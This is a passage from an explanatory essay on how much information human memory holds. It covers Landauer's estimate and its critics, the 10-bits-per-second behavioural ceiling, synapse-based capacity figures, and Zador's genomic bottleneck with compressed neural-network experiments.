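*M*(*t*) = (*r*/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kt*)).

If forgetting continues during sleep, *t* has to include the nights, and 70 years is 2.2 billion seconds. The rate of learning averaged over day and night is 2 × 16/24, or 1.33 bits a second. With *k* = 10⁻⁹, *kt* is 2.2 and the expression in brackets is 0.89, so

*M* = 1.33 billion × 0.89 ≈ 1.2 billion bits.

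That is about 150 MB, close to Landauer's round figure of a billion bits. If people forgot only while awake, the estimate would be 1.5 billion bits.

In this model, half of any set of memories disappears in 22 years. As the store grows, the rate of forgetting approaches the rate of learning, so the total can never pass *r*/*k*, or 1.33 billion bits. A 20-year-old would have about 0.6 billion bits and a 40-year-old nearly a billion, which is 80% of what the same person would have at 70.

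According to Smith, Landauer was uncomfortable with how crude the loss rate was and suspected it had a large error. A rate ten times higher would leave a person with only 130 million bits at age 70, and a rate ten times lower would leave 2.6 billion.

A constant loss rate is also unrealistic, because people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Brady and colleagues asked people to watch a long series of pictures and spot repeats. The viewers caught nearly all repeats with up to 63 other pictures in between, but only about 80% of those that came some two hours after the first showing. At Landauer's rate of a billionth per second, losing 20% of a memory would take seven years, so his rate can apply only to memories that have survived the first hours and days. But some of the learning rates came from tests given within minutes, before most of that early forgetting, which tends to make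 the total too high.

Landauer also assumes that every waking second is as informative as a second spent studying new material, which probably makes his estimate too high. The people in these experiments were paying attention to things they had never seen before. Someone driving to work on a familiar road gets plenty of sensory input but little new information.

### The dispute with Hunter

In 1988 the journal *Cognitive Science* published an attack on the estimate and Landauer's reply. L. Hunter's *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) opened with the words "Landauer's estimate is deeply flawed" (quoted in Smith). The title of Landauer's reply gives the main point of his defence: *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

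That defence answers the objections that the brain has room for more and that it uses many physical parts to store each bit, because neither shows how much a person remembers. A person who has spent forty years in a lighthouse may remember much less than one who has spent them in a city, even if their brains could hold the same amount. But the defence does not help if Landauer made a mistake in converting test scores into bits, because his estimate depends on that conversion.

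Other writers have not always kept to Landauer's distinction. Merkle wrote in the same year that Landauer had measured the "actual functional capacity" of human memory, and Mollica and Piantadosi also call the billion bits a "functional capacity". Dudai (1997) reviewed the subject nine years after the exchange, in *How Big Is Human-Memory, or on Being Just Useful Enough*, and found that science still had only a very partial answer.

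Smith thought Hunter's paper was very poor because it left out all of Smith's criticisms of Landauer. That is a weak reason, since Hunter could have been right about other faults. Smith's criticisms are more useful because they concern the conversion from guesses to bits.

### Smith's correction

Landauer argued that if people can guess about half the missing words in a passage, each word carries about one bit on average. Smith objects that the success rate doesn't measure how uncertain people are about the words that are hard to guess. If half the words were obvious and each of the others could be any of 64 equally likely words, people would still guess about half of all the words correctly. The obvious words would carry no information and the others would carry 6 bits each, so the average would be 3 bits per word, not 1.

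The same problem affects the estimate of what readers remember. If reading a passage taught people 15 words in every 100 that they would otherwise have had to guess from 64 equally likely options, the share of words they guessed correctly would rise from about 48% to about 63%, as Landauer found. The average gain would be 0.9 bits per word, more than twice his figure. The gain could also be smaller than his figure if reading helped mainly with words that people could nearly guess already.

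Smith's other objection is that people could see the text on both sides of each gap. To measure all the information in a passage, they should guess each word from the preceding words only. The surrounding text also hides some of what people remember. Someone who recalls only that a passage was about whaling gets no credit for remembering that if the sentences around the gap mention harpoons.

Smith preferred experiments in which people bet money on what comes next in a text, so that the size of their bets shows how sure they are. Based on the results of one such experiment, Smith estimated that prose contains about 10 bits per word, roughly ten times Landauer's figure. Smith then took 15% of this, because reading had raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. That gives 1.5 bits per word, or 4.5 bits a second, which Smith raised to 6 because the harder words tend to be longer. As a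 check, Smith took 15% of the fastest rates at which people absorb information by reading, 30 to 60 bits a second, which gives 4.5 to 9 bits a second.

Neither calculation is precise. A rise of 15 percentage points in correct guesses does not necessarily mean that people remember 15% of the information. Smith called the figure a crude scaling and wanted someone to repeat all of Landauer's experiments with better methods. But the counterexample is sound, and Landauer's rate for prose is probably too low.

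Smith concluded that an adult remembers about 10 billion bits, but the corrected rates do not support a total that high. At 6 bits a second, a person who forgot nothing would accumulate 8.8 billion bits over 1.47 billion waking seconds. With Landauer's loss rate, which Smith also applied, they would retain 3.6 billion. The table compares the lifetime totals for each rate of learning.

| Source of the rate | Bits per waking second | Total without forgetting | Total with Landauer's loss rate |
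|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest bits that explain Shepard's result | 0.8 | 1.2 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Landauer's average | 2 | 2.9 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Smith, before allowing for longer words | 4.5 | 6.6 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Smith, after allowing for longer words | 6 | 8.8 billion | 3.6 billion |

Landauer's estimate of a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, is within a factor of four of every total in the last column. The totals range from about 60 to 450 megabytes.

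### Later tests of bits per item

Brady and colleagues tested how much detail people remember about each picture. Earlier experiments had usually paired an old picture with a very different new one, so a person could choose correctly by remembering only "a wedding" or "a beach". Fourteen adults looked at 2,500 objects for 3 seconds each, in a five-and-a-half-hour session. They then saw 300 pairs of pictures, each with one old and one new, and chose the old one. While studying the objects, they did not know which ones would be tested or what the alternatives would be.

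When the new picture showed a different kind of object, they were right 92.5% of the time. Their accuracy was 87.6% when it showed another object of the same kind, such as a second teacup, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose, such as a door open instead of closed.

Landauer's formula gives 13.8 bits per object for the pairs with different kinds of object. For the other pairs, Brady and colleagues assumed that people store a few more bits per object. With two extra bits, a similar new object has a one-in-four chance of matching the stored detail. People guess wrong in half of those cases, so the error rate is 12.5%, close to the actual result. Adding two bits to identify the particular object and two for its state brings the total to 17.8 bits.

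Brady and colleagues warn that these bits are like addresses in memory and do not measure visual content. The formula gives the same answer whether people remember 80% of 100 landscapes or 80% of 100 coloured letters. They add that asking more questions about each object would raise the total, but the answers would overlap, since someone who remembers an object's state probably knows something about its orientation too.

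The 13.8 bits also include the information needed to tell 2,500 objects apart. If that is left out, the pairs with different kinds of object give only 2.7 bits per object, because about 15% of new objects seemed familiar. Adding the four bits for detail makes 6.7 bits per object, or 2.2 bits per second of viewing. The full 17.8 bits would make 5.9 bits per second. The lower rate is close to Landauer's average, but the participants were trying to remember every detail and may have learned faster than they would in everyday life.

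Ferrara and colleagues (2017) studied children aged four and six. Mollica and Piantadosi report the children's result as 2^10.43 (about 1,400) unique items, or 10.43 bits per item, and Brady and colleagues' result as 2^13.8 (about 14,000). These figures are the numbers of different codes in the model, and people can remember more items than that. Brady and colleagues stressed that nobody had yet reached the upper limit of visual memory.

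The result depends on the length of the list as well as on accuracy. At the same accuracy, a list ten times as long gives a figure 3.3 bits higher, because each new picture's code must differ from ten times as many stored codes. This accounts for almost the whole gap between 10.4 and 13.8 bits, so the gap does not show that adults remember each picture better than children do.

### Memory prodigies

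Most of the people Landauer studied were not trying to learn anything word for word. People with exceptional memories can remember much more, though usually only for one kind of material.

Rajan Mahadevan recited 31,811 digits of pi from memory. He had to memorise them as if they were random, at 3.3 bits each, for a total of about 106,000 bits, or 13 kilobytes. When he learned grids of random digits, he took in 0.6 to 2.2 bits a second, according to Smith. *One Minute Every Moment* reports that the memory athlete Andrea Muzii learned 630 digits in five minutes, or about 7 bits a second. The Russian mnemonist Solomon Shereshevsky could learn a list of nonsense words at one every three or four seconds and repeat it years later. If each came from a million possible nonsense words, as Smith supposes, he was learning 5 to 7 bits a second. These rates are not far from the ones Landauer and Smith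 give for ordinary people, but exact recall is much harder than recognising a picture or filling in a missing word.

The Shass Pollak, a group of mostly Polish Jews, memorised the 5,422 pages of the Babylonian Talmud so exactly that they could name the word at a given place on a page. Smith estimates that the text contains about 20 million bits (2.5 MB) of information. That is more than Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for the English language but 2% of Landauer's total.

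A much larger estimate is based on a teacher and artist known as Elizabeth. She looked with her right eye at a pattern of a million random dots for three periods of three minutes. Four hours later, she looked at a second pattern with her left eye and described a three-dimensional figure that people can normally see only by viewing both patterns at once. Smith calculated that if she stored 10 bits for every dot, and could store another pattern every 15 minutes for 50 years, her memory would hold 10¹³ bits, 10,000 times Landauer's estimate. But the hidden figures were simple shapes such as a T, and remembering 1% of the dots might have been enough to see them, so Smith's estimates of her learning rate run from 20 to 16,000 bits a second. The evidence for such a large memory is weak because it comes from one person's performance on simple shapes.

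Smith also discusses a woman known as AJ, who could say what she had done on any date since she was 14. Remembering five events a day for 28 years, at 200 bits each, would come to about 10 million bits. Smith considers this a gross underestimate and proposes a better test, which would work on anyone. Researchers would show AJ a film and later ask her questions she could not prepare for, then compare her answers with the guesses of people who had watched only up to the event being asked about.

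### What the tests leave out

Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure how many bits a person gains by learning to ride a bicycle. The estimate also omits other physical skills, such as playing the violin. Such skills can last for decades, and people usually can't put them into words. To count them in Landauer's way, researchers would need a list of possible movements and a measure of how far practice narrows that list. Merkle adds that the estimate leaves out working memory, which holds information for immediate use.

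The tests also can't detect duplication. If the brain stores ten copies of a memory to protect it from damage, a person's answers contain no more information than if it stored one. Smith suggested that people might use ten stored bits for each useful one, and noted that even at 10 billion bits, the brain would have more than 10,000 synapses per bit. Duplication matters much less for measuring what people know than for building a brain, since one copy of each memory would be enough to capture what they know.

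However, the estimate of 0.4 bits per word, like the figures from the Moscow guessing experiments, leaves out the background knowledge an outsider would need. Both groups in the missing-word experiment already knew English and lived in the same society, and anything both groups knew cancelled out when Landauer compared their scores.

Much of what an adult remembers would be needed to describe that person but not to understand people in general. It includes the layout of a childhood home, the faces of former colleagues and the plots of films. A general account would need only what people have in common, such as the fact that they remember the homes they grew up in.

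## Ceilings from the speed of behaviour and the number of synapses

Landauer tried to measure how much information people retain, and two other calculations put a ceiling on that amount. One multiplies the speed at which people process information by the length of a life, and gives about 3 gigabytes (GB). The other multiplies the number of synapses in the brain by the number of bits each could hold, and gives about 60 terabytes (TB), nearly 20,000 times as much.

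### Ten bits a second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) collected almost a century of measurements of how fast people perform tasks. They concluded that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second.

Their first example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. At five characters per word, that makes 10 keystrokes a second. English has only about one bit per character because the next letter is so often predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister ignore small differences in how long the typist holds down each key, since these don't change the text. In general, they define the rate as

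*I* = *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*C*),

where *A* is what the person does in the next second and *C* is the context, including the task and everything the person has done so far. This is an observer's information gain about the next action from learning the context. For a typist who makes no mistakes, the context settles every keystroke, so the second term is zero.

Unlike typing, a contest called Speed Cards requires lasting memory. A competitor looks through a shuffled deck and must recall the order of all 52 cards, starting five minutes after first seeing them. A deck has 52! possible orders, so the order contains log₂(52!), or about 226, bits. The world record holder in 2018 memorised the order in 12.74 seconds, a rate of 17.7 bits a second. That counts only the order, because the competitor already knew what the cards were.

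Other tasks give similar rates. The record holder for memorising binary digits learned 1,467 in five minutes, or 4.9 bits a second. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 11.8 bits a second.

The highest rates in Zheng and Meister's survey are 39 bits a second for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. They acknowledge that the speech figure includes much of the redundancy in language. Their reading figure implies 340 to 540 words a minute. At the average of 238 words a minute that Brysbaert found, the reading rate would be about 20 bits a second. Their figure for the video game Tetris looks too low. They allow up to 36 ways to place a piece and three or four pieces a second, which gives 16 to 21 bits a second, but they report about 7. Ten bits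 a second is therefore a round number for results that range from about 5 to 50.

The senses take in far more than 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister estimate that each of the 6 million cone cells in an eye can transmit 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total. The optic nerve can carry at most about 100 million, so the retina must compress the signal by a factor of ten or more. Nobody has explained how the brain reduces this to 10 bits a second, or why it needs billions of nerve cells to do so.

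### A lifetime at that rate

Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds. At 10 bits a second, a person would take in 25 billion bits, or about 3 GB, in that time. Zheng and Meister make the same calculation for someone who lives to 100 and never sleeps, and get just under 4 GB. They describe this as learning at the pace of a Speed Cards champion, but at the champion's actual rate of 17.7 bits a second, the total over 100 years would be 7 GB. Even at 50 bits a second, the top of their range, a person would take in only 16 GB in 80 years.

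The 3 GB ceiling is about 25 times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits. The ceiling assumes that people work at full speed day and night and forget nothing. Landauer found that people retain about 2 bits per waking second, and then allowed for forgetting. For example, a typist can copy a page accurately and remember hardly any of it an hour later.

Zheng and Meister also use the rate to question stories of photographic memory, such as that of an artist who paints whole cities after seeing them from a helicopter. Suppose that after a 45-minute flight he drew 1,000 buildings on a grid, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, and got them all right. He would have learned 10,000 bits, or about 4 bits a second. Allowing a million styles would only double that. (In fact, the paintings get details of the buildings wrong.)

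### What people absorb without noticing

The main objection to the ceiling is that Zheng and Meister measured deliberate performance, while people may absorb much more without noticing. Scientists who welcomed the paper tended to limit their praise to conscious activity. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into "our conscious thoughts". Britton Sauerbrei, another neuroscientist, commented on the study in The New York Times (2024). According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), he called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates.

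In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle accepts that perception and behaviour seem to stay below 50 bits a second across a wide range of tasks. The essay comes from Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in higher rates. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that all the existing estimates come from people using a natural body to do a fixed task.

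Walking may well involve more than 10 bits a second, but that would not show that people remember more than that. Someone walking over rough ground constantly corrects their balance but has no reason to remember each correction.

Still, people can store more than a limit on what they express would allow. In the experiment by Brady and colleagues, people made only 300 choices between two pictures, which could convey at most 300 bits. But any of the 2,500 objects might have come up, so they had to remember something about most of them. At the lower estimate of 6.7 bits per object, that comes to about 17,000 bits. A ceiling on learning therefore has to come from the rate at which information enters memory. The same experiment put that rate at 2 to 6 bits a second, which is within Zheng and Meister's limit, though it tested only recognition, not skills or habits.

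Zheng and Meister answer the objection with an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The wiring of the kittens' visual cortex partly adapted. A kitten normally sees edges at all angles across 180 degrees, but these kittens saw only a 40-degree range, allowing for head movements. A brain that adapted perfectly would gain log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. The number is small because the same pattern holds across the kitten's whole view, so the brain does not have to learn it separately for each point.

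Strictly, the 2 bits measure how much less uncertain the kitten is about the angle of any one edge. Describing the new range by its centre and width might take about 10 bits. That is still very little, but the argument applies only to patterns that are the same across the whole field of view, and a person's knowledge of faces, accents and streets is not uniform in this way. Zheng and Meister accept that unconscious stimuli could in principle bypass the limit, but say that nobody has convincingly proposed how.

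Some of the evidence for extensive unconscious processing has also weakened. In priming experiments, an image or word that people cannot report seeing affects how they respond to something else. Psychologists have often concluded from this that people process more unconsciously than they can report. *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming* (2020) shows that the usual statistical reasoning is flawed, and that a better analysis gives inconsistent evidence for this conclusion in many of the studies. But these experiments measure brief effects, so they provide little evidence about what a person picks up over years.

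Language is a better test, since children learn most of it without deliberate study. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that children learn 1,900 bits of language a day. At 10 bits a second, a child could take in 576,000 bits in 16 waking hours, so language would use about 0.3% of the limit. Unconscious learning could be many times greater and still stay below the limit.

### Von Neumann's lifetime of nerve impulses

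The largest estimate, 10²⁰ bits, comes from von Neumann, who wanted a rough idea of how much memory the nervous system would need. He assumed that a nerve cell can register about 14 separate impressions a second, at one bit each, and that all 10 billion nerve cells (his figure for the brain) receive them. Over a life of 60 years, or about 2 billion seconds, this gives

14 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits,

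or 35 million terabytes. To turn this flow of signals into a quantity of memory, he also assumed that people never truly forget anything, and that old impressions only move out of the centre of attention.

Merkle thought the figure was almost certainly too high. It counts a signal once for every cell that receives it, so it could count the sight of one dog millions of times. It also counts every impression as new, though most of what a person sees changes little from one moment to the next. If the brain kept all of this in 10¹⁴ synapses, each would have to hold 2.8 million bits. Von Neumann did not claim that synapses stored it, and stressed that nobody knew which parts of the nervous system held memories.

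### Bits per synapse

Estimates based on synapses start from a count of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Researchers long had to guess how many bits to assign to each synapse. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, found a way to measure this in the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories.

Many synapses sit on spines, small knobs on the branches of the receiving cell, and a synapse with a larger spine head is usually stronger. Bartol and colleagues looked for places where one nerve fibre connects twice to the same branch. The two synapses have received the same signals, so they would be the same size if the brain set their strengths perfectly. Any difference in size shows how imprecisely it sets them.

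In 17 pairs from three rats, the typical variation was 8.3% of the average size. Across all the spines, the largest head was 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues worked out how many sizes would fit into that range if 69% of the synapses meant to have a given size fell within its own interval and the rest spilled over into the neighbouring ones:

*N* = log 60 / log(1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015) ≈ 26.

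Choosing among 26 sizes takes 4.7 bits. But if 31% of synapses fall into a neighbouring interval, the resulting reading errors remove about 1.2 bits by the entropy formula, leaving 3.5 bits recoverable.

Later researchers used Shannon's entropy directly. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted 288 spine heads from the same rat data into 24 sizes. Each synapse would hold 4.59 bits if all the sizes were equally common, but holds 4.1 bits given their actual frequencies. The sample is small, and the number of sizes has a standard error of more than five. Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, combined data from several mammals, including humans, and found an average of 2 to 3 bits in the volume or surface area of a spine.

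| Measurement | Bits per synapse | Total for 10¹⁴ synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 | 59 TB |
| Bartol and colleagues, less reading errors | 3.5 | 44 TB |
| Samavat and colleagues | 4.1 to 4.59 | 51 to 57 TB |
| Karbowski and Urban | 2 to 3 | 25 to 38 TB |

The number of synapses is much more uncertain than the number of bits each one stores. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10¹³ synapses would hold 6 TB and 10¹⁵ would hold 590 TB.

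### Why the brain's capacity says little about its content

Zheng and Meister make the same calculation, with 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each, and round the result to 50 TB. They call it a vast overestimate because it assumes that any combination of synaptic strengths would make a working brain. They compare it with their estimate of about 5 GB for everything a person could learn or inherit, which includes a generous allowance for the genome. In their view, the gap means the brain has plenty of room for inefficient or highly redundant storage.

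A person would have to absorb about 200,000 bits a second for 80 years to fill 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each. The optic nerve could deliver that much, but the Speed Cards champion memorised fewer than 18 bits a second.

The brain probably couldn't use all of this capacity. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that only an ideal observer, able to inspect every synapse, could recover all the bits this count allows. A brain has to retrieve memories through cell firing. Signals at a single synapse vary so much that Bartol and colleagues estimated it would take minutes of averaging to reach the precision they measured. New memories can also overwrite old ones. *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* models this process and finds that, when there are few synapses, giving each one more possible strengths hardly increases the information it stores.

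Entropy also can't distinguish a memory from noise. Karbowski and Urban found that spine sizes are almost as random as they could be for their average size, which makes their entropy high, but random growth could produce the same result. They also found that spine lengths and head widths in the human hippocampus have much the same distribution at age 2 as at age 71. A calculation based on that distribution would give a toddler and a 71-year-old about the same number of bits per spine, even if the older person knows much more.

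Measuring the information that synapses actually hold would require calculating the mutual information between a person's experiences and the state of their synapses. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) develops a theory for calculating this in simple model networks, and says that no such framework existed before. Applying it to a human brain would also require a record of what the person had learned.

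The brain may not keep its oldest memories in synapses. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, notes that most spines in the hippocampus last only about two weeks, and that fruit flies can remember an odour they learned as larvae even though the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. He suggests that lasting memories depend on which genes are active in a cell, though he acknowledges that this is speculative. If he is right, the number of synapses would not set a ceiling on memory.

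Even where synapses hold information, many of them may repeat it. The human retina has millions of nerve cells but only about 100 types, and a cell's type largely determines which others it connects to. Zheng and Meister note that a change in one gene can therefore alter the wiring in the same way at thousands of places. Listing those connections one by one would take far more bits than stating the rule that produces them.

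## The genome as a ceiling on what can be innate

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) showed that the human genome is much too small to hold a list of the brain's connections.

The first is the capacity of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion nucleotides, each of which is one of four chemical letters and so carries at most 2 bits. That makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 GB, which Zador rounds up to 1 GB. (A person inherits one copy from each parent, but the two are so alike that the second adds little.)

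The second is the length of the list. Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Naming the neuron at the other end of a synapse means picking one of 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. The whole list takes

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 460 TB. That is some 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if every nucleotide helped to wire the brain. It also leaves out the strength of each connection, which would add a few bits per synapse.

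The exact figure depends on how one writes the list. Ignoring the order of a neuron's 1,000 targets, which makes no difference to the wiring, lowers the figure to about 28 bits per synapse, but the list is still nearly 500,000 times too long for the genome. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) gets 10²² bits by giving every possible interaction its own bit. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a naive listing of a mouse's wiring would take roughly 10 TB, and calls this an overestimate of what a mouse needs because it allows for too many possible wiring diagrams.

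Zador concluded that the genome must contain rules for wiring the brain. A rule can be short even if the network is large. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. He called the mismatch in size between the genome and the brain's wiring the genomic bottleneck, because any innate ability that evolution produces has to fit through the genome to reach the next generation.

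### Small brains and large genomes

The mismatch arises only in large brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its wiring is largely the same in every member of an inbred strain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi, Zador and colleagues calculated that a table with one bit for every pair of neurons would take 302², or about 90,000 bits. The worm's genome can hold about 200 million bits, enough to store this table about 2,000 times.

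The fruit fly is in between. *Unveiling and Steering Connectome Organization with Interpretable Latent Variables* (2025) applies Zador's argument to the fly, whose brain has more than 100,000 neurons and so about 10 billion possible connections. At one bit each, these take 1.25 GB. The paper compares this with a genome of about 1 GB, which is the figure for humans. A fly's genome is about a twentieth of the size, so the wiring would take about 30 times as much space as the genome. Listing only the connections that exist would reduce this ratio.

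A larger genome does not imply a more complex brain. The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human. Zador takes this as a sign that the human genome could have been much larger, and that its small size may be an advantage because it favours general rules over ones that work only in special cases. The lungfish presumably does not have 40 times as much innate knowledge as a person, so a genome can have far more capacity than it uses to encode innate knowledge.

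The human genome could hold 0.75 GB, which is 500 times Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of what people learn of English and six times Landauer's estimate of what an adult remembers. That is too little to specify every connection in the brain, but it leaves room for a great deal of innate knowledge. The limit is lower if much of the DNA has no function, and it also applies to anything the genome contributes to human values.

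### Behaviour that animals are born with

Zador also argued that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders hatch ready to hunt, and a colt can walk within hours of birth. By contrast, engineers used more than 10 million labelled examples to train one system that answers questions about images. A child who asked a question every waking second would need about half a year to get that many answers.

He also gave an evolutionary reason. Suppose two species reach the same level of skill as adults, but one has 98% of it at birth and the other has only 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. More members of the first species will survive the month, and they will reproduce sooner. Learning is more useful when the surroundings change too quickly for evolution to keep up, or when they differ from place to place. An animal that eats fruit might have an innate tendency to look for trees, but it has to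 learn where the trees are.

His most detailed example is burrowing in deer mice. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel, a nest chamber and an escape tunnel, while a closely related species digs short, simple burrows. Metz, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution and Genetics of Precocious Burrowing Behavior in Peromyscus Mice*, had mothers of each species raise young of the other, but the young dug their own species' burrows. Oldfield mice started at 17 days old, ten days before their relatives, and the juveniles' burrows were small versions of adult burrows.

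The difference between the two species may require very little DNA. According to *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation*, the complex burrow probably evolved through changes at only a few places in the genome, which separately affect features such as the length of the entrance tunnel and the presence of an escape tunnel. The complex burrow therefore has a low conditional complexity given the simple one, but specifying the burrowing behaviour as a whole might take many more bits.

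Zador's example from primates is that monkeys prefer faces to other things even if they have never seen a face before. *Face processing in animal models* describes experiments in which Japanese macaques saw no faces for several months. They still preferred faces, and liked human ones as much as monkey ones. After researchers let them see only one kind, their preference shifted towards it. The monkeys were born with a coarse preference, which experience then refined.

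Other innate abilities also require the animal to learn the details. When rat pups first explore an open space, cells in the hippocampus begin to respond to particular places, so the tendency to form a map is innate. The rat learns the contents of the map, which change with every new environment. Zador suggests that children may acquire language in a similar way, with innate circuits that help them learn a particular vocabulary and syntax quickly.

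### Growing a large network from a small one

Rules that produce a grid are easy to write down, but it is less obvious that short rules could produce a network that does something useful as soon as it exists. Shuvaev and colleagues tested this with artificial neural networks, which consist of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights.

In one study, a small "genomic" network generated the weights of a large one. Each unit in the large network had a binary label. The small network took the labels of two units and output the weight of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produced the whole large network. The labels represent the molecules on a neuron's surface that help growing nerve fibres find their targets.

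The aim was to minimise

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *λH*(*G*),

where *G* is the artificial genome, *E*₀ is the large network's error rate before any training of its own, and *H* is the information in the genome. The number *λ* sets how much accuracy is worth giving up for a smaller genome. In practice, Shuvaev and colleagues used the number of adjustable values in the small network, its parameters, as a stand-in for *H*. They chose a size and then made the error as low as they could.

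They did this in rounds. In each round, they trained the large network briefly on the task, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network could do this only roughly because it was too small to memorise them. Its rough copy became the starting point for the next round. After 500 rounds, they measured how well a large network performed with weights produced by the small one, before any further training.

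The first task was to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. The second was to sort colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. Guessing would be right 10% of the time on either task.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Parameters in the genomic network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after full ordinary training |
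|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 1,353 | 470-fold | 91% | 98% |
| MNIST digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 9,378 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

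When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, accuracy fell to chance. The network's initial ability therefore depended on which connection had which weight, not just on the general range of weights.

Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped that compression would pick out features useful for other tasks, but at first it didn't. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights, as if it had to unlearn the digits first. The researchers suspected that the digit task was too simple to require general knowledge about images.

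The results were better with photographs. A network generated for CIFAR-10 learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the training images, compared with about 20 for a random start. Copying all 1.4 million weights of a trained network worked no better, so the compressed version had kept whatever was useful for the new task. When only the first layer was transferred, which handles the simplest visual features, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for the copy. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting at random, presumably because those layers were specific to the original photographs.

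Shuvaev and colleagues also tested tasks that a network learns by trial and error. For the video game BeamRider, a network of 3.3 million parameters could play about as well from the start as after ordinary training, even with about 3,500-fold compression. They found similar results for Space Invaders.

The last task was to make a simulated cheetah run. The network had only 6,092 parameters, and the researchers compressed it 4.9-fold. Networks that started from random weights often found odd ways of moving, such as tumbling or sliding upside down. The compressed networks ran normally from the first attempt. When the researchers increased gravity by 50%, the compressed networks did poorly at first but adapted much faster than copies of the uncompressed ones. This supports Zador's idea that a small genome favours general solutions, at least for this task.

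### What artificial networks can show about brains

These experiments show that a short description can be enough for a network to do a task well without any experience of its own. At 32 bits per parameter, the genomic network that reached 94% on digits takes about 63,000 bits, or 8 kilobytes, while the network it generates takes 2.5 MB. The 8-kilobyte figure is an upper bound on the complexity of a fairly good digit reader, given a decoder that already contains the large network's layout and the scheme for labelling its units.

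The compression ratios are a poor guide to what is possible in brains, because they depend on how oversized the original network was. Engineers can often delete 90% of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. The human brain would need a ratio of about 600,000, some 170 times the 3,500 that worked for BeamRider.

A network's size alone need not prevent a small genome from encoding it. Each label in a network of *N* units needs only log₂ *N* binary digits, so going from a thousand units to 10¹¹ lengthens each label from 10 digits to 37. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genomic network therefore grows very slowly as the large network grows. But that minimum is only enough to tell the units apart, and these experiments don't show how many more bits it takes to describe the wiring of a working human brain.

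The training also differed from evolution because the weights that the large network learned in one round went directly into the artificial genome for the next, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. Natural selection uses much less information, since it depends only on which animals survive and reproduce. Shuvaev and colleagues call their procedure biologically unrealistic, though they expect its overall effect to be similar. The procedure can show that a compact genome for a task exists, but not that evolution would find it.

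Real neurons would also need a way to get their labels. In the digit experiment, the researchers assigned labels by hand, and each input unit's label gave its position in the image. One proposal is that brain cells inherit this information from their ancestor cells. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain’s Family Tree*, Stan Kerstjens, Zador and colleagues found patterns of gene activity in developing mouse and zebrafish brains that fit this idea. Cells with a common ancestor tend to stay near one another, so a cell's ancestry indicates roughly where it is. If each division marked the two daughter cells differently, 37 rounds of division could give each of 10¹¹ cells a unique label without the genome having to list them.

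Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, built networks from identical modules and used a small "genomic" network to generate the links between them. The tasks involved remembering strings of ones and zeros. When they trained the links directly, the number of parameters rose in proportion to the number of modules and to the square of their size. With the genomic network, it stayed almost constant as they added modules. When the modules were small, networks with generated links also withstood random changes to those links better than networks with directly trained links.

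*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports that networks grown from a compact genome were 8.4 times as likely to be competent as randomly wired ones. The comparison is rough because only 65 random networks were competent and the two groups had different weight distributions.

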